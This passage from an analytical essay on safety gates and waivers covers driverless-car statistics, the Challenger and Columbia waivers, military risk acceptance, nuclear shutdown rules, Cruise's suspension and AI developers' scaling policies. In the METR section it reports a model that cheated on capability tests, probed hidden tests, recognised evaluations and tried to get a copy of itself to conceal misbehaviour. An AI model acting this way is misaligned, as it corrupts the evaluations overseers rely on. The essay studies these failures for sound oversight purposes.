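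That is the best case. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 96. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

Kalra and Paddock's 400-year figure concerns what a company could demonstrate before release. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the software engineer Jones (2025) calls the figure "just silly" because nothing limits a company to a hundred cars. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would need 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but a company with that many cars on public roads has already released them.

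Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since provided a real example. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts the difference at 55 crashes. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance.

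Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and Clubic reports that the company still hasn't driven far enough to separate the two. Ten years after Kalra and Paddock's report, Waymo has only just driven the distance they said was needed in the best case, and it was carrying passengers while it did so.

Waymo's result also depends heavily on the comparison. By March 2026, its cars had been in 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.91. Waymo would look barely better than a human driver if compared with the national figure that Kalra and Paddock used, which is 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is fairer because it covers the same kinds of street in the same cities, leaves out motorways, and adjusts for injuries that people never report to the police. A regulator who wrote "no worse than a human driver" into a gate without specifying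 which drivers and which roads would not have settled what counts as a pass.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, supports the general finding. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, it found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The researchers first had to decide which crashes to count. Driverless companies had reported 736 on public roads while the automation was engaged, but IIHS judged that only 22% were serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo was also the only company to publish its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

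Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car with worse equipment, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This matters when judging whether Waymo's software drives better than a person in an equally modern car, but less when a city is deciding whether to let Waymo in, because Waymo's cars would replace those already on its streets.

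All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but Waymo's surroundings have changed as the company has moved into new cities. Strigini, whom Jones quotes, grants that this assumption is normally wrong. He thinks the calculation is still useful, because if a safety claim would need more evidence than anyone has even under ideal conditions, it is certainly overoptimistic.

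A regulator can still set a measurable gate for driverless cars if it approves their release in stages. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so by the rule of three, only about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. A somewhat larger fleet could pass even with a few injuries. The regulator could permit a small fleet, let it expand only if the injury rate is low enough, and wait to assess the death rate until the fleet is large enough to measure it. Other road users would bear some risk in the meantime, but much less than if the company had launched everywhere at once.

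### Three results for one AI model

AI developers can run a dangerous-capability test as often as they like, but they may not agree on what the result means.

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the model cheated more than any other public model it had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its early submissions to find out what the hidden tests were.

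METR could count these attempts as failures, discard them, or count them as successes. The table compares the results with an invented gate, under which a developer must hold back any model with a time horizon above 24 hours:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict on the estimate alone | Verdict on the highest plausible value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Release | Hold back |
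| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Hold back | Hold back |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None published | Hold back | Hold back |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, partly because the test has too few long tasks. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the most informative tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A developer could have used that result in a gate fairly easily. The test has become less precise as models' time horizons have approached the length of its longest tasks, which is also when a gate would start to matter.

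Counting cheating as failure is the lenient choice in a test for dangerous capabilities, because failing a task that would show the model to be dangerous counts in favour of release. With the ambulance software, a failed test call counts against it. METR sensibly treats cheating as failure because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But a model that can find and exploit a weakness in its testers' software has shown some other ability, and a gate on time horizons would record the exploit as a failed coding task.

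A low score may also reflect too little effort by the testers. If a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts, somebody who can run it twenty times and recognise a right answer will get at least one about 88% of the time. In its October 2024 review of the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Such tests show only the minimum a model can do, so a developer can't rule out a danger from a low score alone.

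This difficulty partly explains why, as Anthropic admitted in February 2026, ruling out its threshold for automating AI research took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. The threshold's wording was also ambiguous. The version that took effect later that month referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. These are different thresholds, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. That settles what a company should look for, but a doubling will still be hard to measure before it has happened.

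### Models that recognise tests

The zero-failure rule also assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Unlike ambulance software, which cannot distinguish a recorded call from a live one, a frontier AI model may be able to detect a test and could then behave differently.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues asked models and people to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one test example and one real one, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then, the first half of 2025. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol.

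Recognising a test doesn't distort the result if the model behaves the same way regardless. If it behaves better, its measured failure rate will be too low. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 3% of real uses, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate under test is only 0.3%, so it has about a 41% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, which would wrongly be taken to show that its rate is below 1%. A model that couldn't recognise tests would have about one chance in 9,000. More trials of the same kind would eventually produce a failure, but the measured rate would still be about a tenth of the real one.

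METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour fairly reassuring, because its cheating and its attempts to hide misconduct were obvious enough for both OpenAI and METR to catch. If a later model showed much less of this behaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported one incident in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A developer can't easily base a release gate on such a test, because zero failures could mean either that the model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour well.

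More evidence from outside the test would help. METR credits OpenAI with monitoring how its own staff use the model, which revealed several incidents. It also credits OpenAI with not training the model to make its written reasoning look better, because such training would encourage the model to hide its intentions. Evaluators can compare the incidents and the written reasoning with the test results. But METR thinks nobody can tell from an ordinary evaluation before release whether a model has merely become better at evading the monitors, because checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

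### What to do with an unclear result

Whoever writes a gate has to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In a test of 1,000 emergencies, we can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1% if there are 4 misses or fewer, and above 1% if there are 16 or more. A result from 5 to 15 is inconclusive, and the first version of the ambulance software was in this range, with 8 misses.

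One rule is to treat an unclear result as a failure, as the ambulance service's gate already does. The other is to leave the decision to someone's judgement. The medical director would then refuse the release outright only at 16 or more misses. Between 5 and 15, she would consider which calls the software missed, how the old system compares, and what the nurses say.

The choice depends partly on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that releasing an unsafe version does *k* times as much harm as holding back a safe one, and that the chance the version is unsafe is *q*. Holding it back is better when *qk* is greater than 1 − *q*, or

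*q* > 1 / (*k* + 1)

If *k* is 20, the director should refuse whenever the chance that the version is unsafe is above about 5%. Almost any unclear result will leave the chance above that level, so she might as well adopt the first rule and avoid arguing each case. If *k* is 2, she should refuse only when the chance is above 33%, and her judgement about the particular case becomes useful.

It also depends on whether more testing would help. With 5,000 emergencies, the unclear range shrinks to 39 to 62 misses, or about 0.8% to 1.2%. A developer has good reason to pay for the extra calls if an unclear result counts as a failure, but may prefer to spend the money on a persuasive report if it can appeal to the director's judgement. The service should fix the testing schedule in advance and count every call, including the disappointing first thousand. It should also make the rule at each check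 slightly stricter than it would be for a single check, because repeated checks give the system more chances to pass by luck.

If no feasible amount of testing can settle whether a system meets the threshold, the first rule bans its release. Applied to a one-in-a-billion failure rate, that rule would have grounded every airliner with computerised controls. The second rule also has a weakness, which follows from Littlewood and Strigini's work. When the test adds little evidence, the judge's conclusion is mostly what she already believed. She should therefore write down her opinion and reasons before seeing the results, so others can tell how much the evidence changed her mind.

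METR used both a fixed rule and judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol. It first counted each doubtful attempt as a failure, but this didn't produce a number it could trust. It then judged from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond existing ones. On that basis, it thought the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement.

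The conclusion seems reasonable, but a trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump, which is what a threshold is most needed to catch. Some of the other evidence came from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. METR, which had signed a confidentiality agreement, says that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. For that reason, METR says, the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

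Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was a compromise between the two rules. The company's policy required a written case only for a model over the research threshold. That case had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them. But when Anthropic launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every later model that was clearly more capable. By writing one for Opus 4.6, Anthropic did much of what the policy required for a model over the threshold, without having to settle whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

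This works because writing a report is a much smaller burden than losing a release. Anthropic made a similar compromise in May 2025 when it switched on stronger safeguards without clear evidence of danger. OpenAI also tightened its controls in August 2026, after saying it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. A developer can treat doubt as failure when failing means more work or tighter safeguards, but it faces the pressure Karnofsky described if failing means abandoning the model.

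## How gates are waived and approvals withdrawn

In July 1985, when NASA was trying to fly the space shuttle about once a month, it placed a gate on the seals in the shuttle's boosters. Over the next six months it launched shuttles seven times without fixing the seals. On the seventh launch, on 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart after 73 seconds because hot gas had escaped through a booster joint, and all seven people on board died. The Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident explains in unusual detail why the gate stopped none of these launches.

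### The launch constraint on the shuttle's seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The primary ring held back the burning gas, and the secondary ring would take over if the primary failed. NASA required nearly every shuttle system to survive a single failure. But by late 1982, managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, had concluded from tests that these joints opened slightly under pressure and could leave the secondary ring useless. They reclassified the joints as "Criticality 1", meaning that one failure could destroy the shuttle.

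The joints no longer met NASA's rule, so the agency waived it for them in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Two officials later said NASA did this so the launch could go ahead, though the man who signed the waiver denied it. The waiver also covered later flights, so in effect it relaxed the rule.

In June 1985, engineers took apart a joint between a shuttle booster and its nozzle that had flown in April. The primary O-ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded 4.3 mm of the ring, which was about 7 mm thick, although the project had predicted at most 1.8 mm. The gas had also begun to erode the secondary ring. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center responded with a launch constraint, which by its own definition meant that the problem had to be resolved before the next flight unless there was enough evidence that it wouldn't occur on that flight.

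Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, imposed the constraint and could also waive it. He waived it for six consecutive flights and, by his own account, for Challenger. When the Commission asked him what a constraint meant, he said the project had to "address" the problem at each readiness review by presenting data on whether the latest damage was within the range it had seen before. He was therefore treating the constraint as an advisory target, although Marshall had defined it as a hard gate.

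Even a missed advisory target has to be reported. NASA required projects to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers, but the booster project did not do so. Jesse Moore, who ran NASA's space flight division and chaired the final review, did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Neither did Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, or Gene Thomas, the launch director.

Challenger launched in January 1986 without a recorded waiver because Marshall's records no longer listed the constraint. The previous December, Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had asked Marshall to close the seal problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the Commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it". Marshall wanted to clear problems that had been open for more than six months. Mulloy said he had rejected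 the request, but staff marked the problem as closed five days before the launch.

The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was between two booster segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he hadn't constrained those joints too, since the damage to the nozzle joint had cast doubt on the project's predictions for both. He replied that erosion of a secondary ring was new and that engineers had seen it only in the nozzle joint. Even so, if Marshall had enforced the constraint until engineers had a reliable fix, Challenger would probably not have flown that January.

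### The night before the launch

On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch time would be about −3°C. The seals on the coldest previous launch had been at 12°C, and more soot had blown past the primary rings on that flight than on any earlier one. Cold rubber is stiff, so it is slow to fill a widening gap. When the metal moved away from the rings in one of Thiokol's tests, a ring at 38°C stayed in contact with it, but a ring at 10°C had not regained contact after ten minutes.

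In a teleconference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended waiting until the seals were at least 12°C. Mulloy disputed the evidence. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Lund's superior, Jerald Mason, told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching.

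Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against the launch, admitted he couldn't quantify his concern. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 24°C, so the cold might not matter. But the group was comparing only flights with damaged seals. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four launches at 17°C or below, but on only three of the twenty at 19°C or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold launches would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

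Mulloy also complained that Thiokol was trying to create a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He was right that this was a bad time to create one, but NASA had seen the damage from a cold launch a year earlier and could have set the criterion then.

Later that night, Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about a criterion that the launch would miss. Stormy seas were driving back the booster recovery ships, and NASA might lose some parachutes. Mulloy told the Commission that this criterion was "an advisory call", not a "hard" one, and that it required him and Aldrich to discuss the problem. Aldrich decided to go ahead. Mulloy didn't mention the seals. The launch broke no criterion for them and in his view needed no waiver, so he considered the matter settled at his own level.

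The advisory criterion worked as intended, but its purpose was to protect parachutes. The next morning, an inspection crew measured about −13°C on part of the right-hand booster and didn't report it, because there was no criterion for surface temperature either. Thomas later testified that NASA wouldn't have launched if the criteria had included Thiokol's 12°C minimum. Even an advisory minimum would have obliged Mulloy to tell Aldrich about the argument.

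### Normalisation of deviance

The engineers who designed the joint expected no erosion at all. Over four years, the project came to accept more and more of it:

| Flight | Damage | Why the shuttle kept flying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a primary ring by 1.3 mm | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded the primary rings in two joints | Engineers calculated a maximum of 2.3 mm, and a ring missing 2.4 mm had sealed in a test |
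| January 1985 | Gas got past primary rings and heated a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| April 1985 | Gas eroded a primary ring by 4.3 mm and also eroded the secondary | The project blamed its leak test, changed it, and waived the constraint |

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because NASA treated each safe return as a reason to lower its standards a little. Safe returns were weak evidence of safety, since even if conditions had been the same every time, 24 successful flights could show with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster was below about 12% per flight.

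In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process she called "normalisation of deviance". In her account, engineers see a sign of danger and formally acknowledge that the risk has risen. They then review the evidence and find a reason to accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. The damage they accepted becomes part of the standard for judging the next flight.

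Vaughan set out to find misconduct and thought broken rules were essential to proving it, as she explains in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She came to believe that the managers had largely followed the rules, and that the waivers she had taken for violations were a normal NASA procedure. Routine waivers are more worrying than misconduct because NASA couldn't fix the problem by replacing a few managers. But her account fits the unreported launch constraint less well, since the Commission found that Marshall had failed to meet a reporting requirement.

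The sociologist Charles Perrow objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had mistaken an exercise of power for an effect of culture. Some of the engineers had not come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and his colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. On the night before the launch, managers overruled the engineers. The Commission concluded that they did so at Marshall's urging and "to accommodate a major customer".

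Perrow's explanation seems to fit that night better, and Vaughan's the years before it. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions, meaning those within the project's experience. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people have stopped noticing their departures from a standard, somebody from outside has to compare their decisions with the original standard. If they notice but lose the argument, they need to be able to appeal to somebody who isn't responsible for the schedule.

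### Taking waivers away from the programme

The presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger accident found that safety offices at two NASA centres reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check, and that nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference held the night before the launch. It recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, and a policy on imposing and removing launch constraints. NASA created the office in 1986 and reapproved its list of critical parts before flying again in 1988, but the shuttle programme could still waive its own technical requirements.

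On 1 February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth, again killing seven people. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. NASA's specifications allowed no debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had hit it so often that managers treated the damage as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that the programme held more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, over a third of which had not been reviewed in ten years.

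The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would be the "sole waiver-granting authority for all technical standards" (quoted by Spaceflight Now). "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte (reported by Warwick for FlightGlobal). NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, so the programme couldn't cut its budget. The authority would also verify that each shuttle was ready to launch and decide which events counted as anomalies. Before Challenger, the booster project had decided that for itself. It hadn't classed erosion as an anomaly, so the damage never appeared in the anomaly reports sent to Aldrich.

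According to SpaceRef, NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority, and the group monitoring its return to flight judged that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. A new engineering and safety centre also provided what NASA described as independent testing, analysis and review. NASA later divided the technical authority among engineering, safety and health officials who don't report to the programmes they oversee.

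In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both refused to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged Discovery, which flew safely that July. The gate could therefore still be waived over the objections of independent officials. Griffin heard those objections, gave his reasons for going ahead and took responsibility for the decision, whereas the engineers' objection to launching Challenger in 1986 never reached the people who decided to launch.

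### Bigger risks need a more senior signature

The American military has a rule for sending decisions like this upwards. MIL-STD-882E, its standard for system safety, grades each hazard by how much harm it could do and how likely it is. The grade determines who may accept the risk. For a hazard that could kill somebody, the standard's example probabilities and the Pentagon's 2015 instruction on acceptance, which NDIA (2015), a defence industry association, reproduces in a set of slides, combine like this:

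| Chance of the accident over the system's life | Risk level | Who may accept it | Must the users' representative agree? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | The Component Acquisition Executive, who heads procurement for a whole service, such as the Army | Yes |
| From 1 in a million up to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | A Program Executive Officer, who oversees several programmes | Yes |
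| Below 1 in a million | Medium | The programme manager | No |

The programme manager may also accept risks rated "low", but a hazard that could kill somebody can't be rated low unless engineers eliminate it. Somebody has to accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it, including people taking part in a test or demonstration. If accidents or complaints later show that the risk is higher than expected, the text reprinted by AcqNotes requires the appropriate official to accept the revised risk.

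Under this scheme, a manager in Mulloy's position would have needed more senior officials to accept the risk from the seals, unless somebody had rated a disaster as less likely than one in a million. Those officials also have other programmes to think about, so a delay to one programme matters less to them. Asking them for permission is embarrassing, which gives the programme manager a reason to fix the problem instead.

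The scheme's weakness is that whoever rates a risk also determines who decides whether to accept it. Moving a lethal hazard from just above one in a million to just below it returns the decision to the programme manager, who wants to finish the system. At such small probabilities, the rating depends heavily on judgement. Carelessness can have the same effect. Five weeks after the Challenger accident, Marshall's problem reports still listed the failed joint as having a working backup, although Marshall had decided in 1982 that it did not. The programme manager should therefore not have the final say on the rating.

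### What a waiver should record

A sound waiver gives a reason, a scope, an expiry date, compensating measures and a signatory. The medical director's waiver for the first version of the ambulance software has all five. NASA's 1983 waiver for the booster joints was much looser:

| Entry | Ambulance software | Booster joints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason | The district's old system is about to shut down | Tests, and experience with an earlier rocket, suggested that the primary ring would hold |
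| Scope | One version of the software, in one district | The joints between booster segments, on flight after flight |
| Expiry | After ninety days | Still in use when Challenger flew, almost three years later |
| Compensating measures | A nurse listens to every unflagged call | A leak test before each flight |
| Signatory | The medical director | A senior official at NASA headquarters |

The reason for a waiver should explain both why the system can't meet the requirement now and why it is safe enough without meeting it. NASA argued only that the shuttle's booster joints were safe enough, which would have been just as good an argument for never fixing them.

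The expiry date matters because risks add up. If a faulty seal gives each flight a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in seven flights is about 7%. But an official who considers one flight at a time sees only a 1% risk, and each safe return makes the next waiver easier to sign. The medical director could require any renewal to go to her superior, with the total time under waiver written at the top. Otherwise repeated waivers can relax a gate without anyone deciding to relax it, whereas AI developers that have relaxed their gates have had to rewrite a policy to do so.

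Somebody also has to check that the compensating measures work. The shuttle's leak test forced air between the two O-rings to check that they sealed. At low pressure, the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas could hide a leak, so engineers raised the pressure. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition these could direct jets of hot gas onto the rings. The share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% after the first pressure increase, and to 88% after the second. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew that the test could make holes, but they kept it because they wanted proof that the rings sealed.

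A waiver should probably also record who disagreed with it. On the morning of the Challenger launch, William Lucas, the director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, saw Thiokol's faxed recommendation to go ahead, signed by one of its vice-presidents, and understood that everyone now agreed. He told the Rogers Commission that he would have objected had he known that Thiokol's engineers were almost unanimously against launching.

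### Reactors that have to shut down on time

Waivers concern systems proposed for release. Once a system is running, the people who depend on it usually want it to continue, and the regulator has to make the case for stopping it. American nuclear licences avoid this argument for many equipment failures by specifying in advance when the reactor must shut down.

Each licence includes limiting conditions for operation, which federal rules define as the lowest level of equipment performance that the reactor needs to run safely. If the plant falls below one, the operator must shut down or follow the remedy in the licence, which usually allows a fixed time for repairs. A plant might have two connections to the electricity grid and two emergency diesel generators, for example. For reactors made by Westinghouse, the NRC's standard conditions set these times, though individual plants may have different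 ones:

| What has failed | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| One diesel generator | 72 hours to repair it |
| One diesel generator and one grid connection | 12 hours to restore either |
| Both diesel generators | 2 hours to restore one |
| Any three of the four power sources | No repair time; the operator must begin to prepare for shutdown within an hour |

If the operator misses one of the repair deadlines, they must shut the reactor down within another 6 hours and have it cold within 36. The time limits work because the risk depends on how long the fault lasts. If a plant loses grid power once every twenty years on average, the chance of losing it in a given 72 hours is only about 1 in 2,400, and the second generator would probably start if it did. Running for a year with only one generator would be far more dangerous.

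If a repair will slightly overrun its deadline and shutting down would add risk, the plant may ask the NRC for a "notice of enforcement discretion", a promise not to enforce the condition for a short time. The NRC, not the plant's manager, makes the decision. In an emergency, a licensed senior operator may approve a departure from the licence if it is immediately necessary to protect the public.

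However, the time limit only starts once somebody establishes that the plant no longer meets the condition. In 2001 the NRC suspected that Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, had cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. The licence didn't permit any leak there, but nobody had proved that one existed. NRC staff drafted an order for the plant to shut down for an inspection by 31 December. The owner wanted to wait until it next refuelled the reactor, and the two sides settled on 16 February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 cm of steel and left less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the reactor's cooling water. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had agreed to the later date largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

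### The suspension of Cruise's permits

California used more discretion with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had given Cruise permits to test driverless cars and to offer them to the public. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet there while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

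On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her and stopped, then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. On 24 October the DMV suspended both driverless permits with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for the public's operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.

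The second finding concerned a meeting the day after the crash. The DMV said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV also said it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate later reported that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud.

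The DMV had no numerical limit to apply, and one crash is weak evidence of how often a fleet crashes. But every car ran much the same software, so another car in the same situation would probably have done the same thing, and the DMV could reasonably act on a single case. The DMV also relied on Cruise to report what its cars did, so it had good reason to suspend the permits if it could no longer trust those reports, even if the cars' overall record was good.

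The suspension had no fixed length. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps for getting its permits back and said it would not restore them until it was satisfied that the company had met the requirements. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, so it could gather evidence for its return. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never got its driverless permits back.

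## How AI developers wrote and rewrote their own gates

California could stop Cruise because Cruise needed the state's permits. In 2023 no American regulator issued permits for AI models, so Anthropic set gates for itself when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company writes its own gates, judges whether its models have passed, and can change the rules afterwards. All three have since changed their rules, and Anthropic has changed its rules the most.

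### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASL) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess would be ASL-1, and Anthropic classified its own models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed a limited ability to act on its own.

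Each level required its own safeguards, and this requirement was a hard gate. If a model reached a level before Anthropic had the safeguards ready, the company would have to pause training or delay the release until they were in place.

Anthropic also had to detect that a model was nearing dangerous capabilities before it reached them. It promised to test a model at least every three months, and whenever its effective compute (computing power combined with the efficiency of the training methods) had grown fourfold. A model was supposed to fail the tests while it still needed a sixfold increase in effective compute to become dangerous. If a model barely passed one test, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next without making it dangerous.

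The policy had one exception, for an extreme emergency. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help prevent it. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

### Version 2 and the footnote about insiders

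In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found a few small breaches, including one set of tests finished three days late. The new version of the policy allowed six months between tests instead of three, because the company thought the shorter interval led to rushed work. That may well be right, but an outsider would see a company miss a deadline and then double the time allowed.

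The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records several other changes in version 2. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help now triggered further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, and replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This was stricter because it put the burden of proof on the company, but it left outsiders without a result they could check. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

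A footnote in version 2 also broadened the emergency exception. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The exception didn't require the rival to be a rogue state or the catastrophe to be imminent. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and to press the American government to regulate.

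On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it covers. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections.

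Anthropic explained that it expected the danger from biological weapons to come from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, and that few employees were capable of stealing the model. For automated AI research, it said the main worry was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft. These are decent arguments, but Anthropic could have made them in 2024, when it had no model waiting. The amendment also settled the staff dispute that Karnofsky described, about whether the standard covered sophisticated employees, in the company's favour just before it had to comply. This relaxation is hard to spot because the standard kept its name and most of its text.

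### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic divided the measures it had previously required of itself into plans that it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". By version 3.4, in July, the division looked like this:

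| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly help people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing it |
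| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detecting and responding to the threat | The same argument for well-funded attackers, which probably requires security that can resist most state hacking |
| Carry out sabotage in a setting where people rely on it heavily | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors it | A strong argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
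| Automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it | Do ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, assess the model's alignment, and improve its own search for jailbreaks | A strong argument that hostile states, malicious staff and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

The ASL-3 protections include classifiers that screen conversations for weapons content, controls on who may bypass them, and measures against theft. Anthropic has committed not to release a dangerous model without these protections, so they still work as a gate. The plans in the last two rows involve a lot of work, but Anthropic can release models before finishing it.

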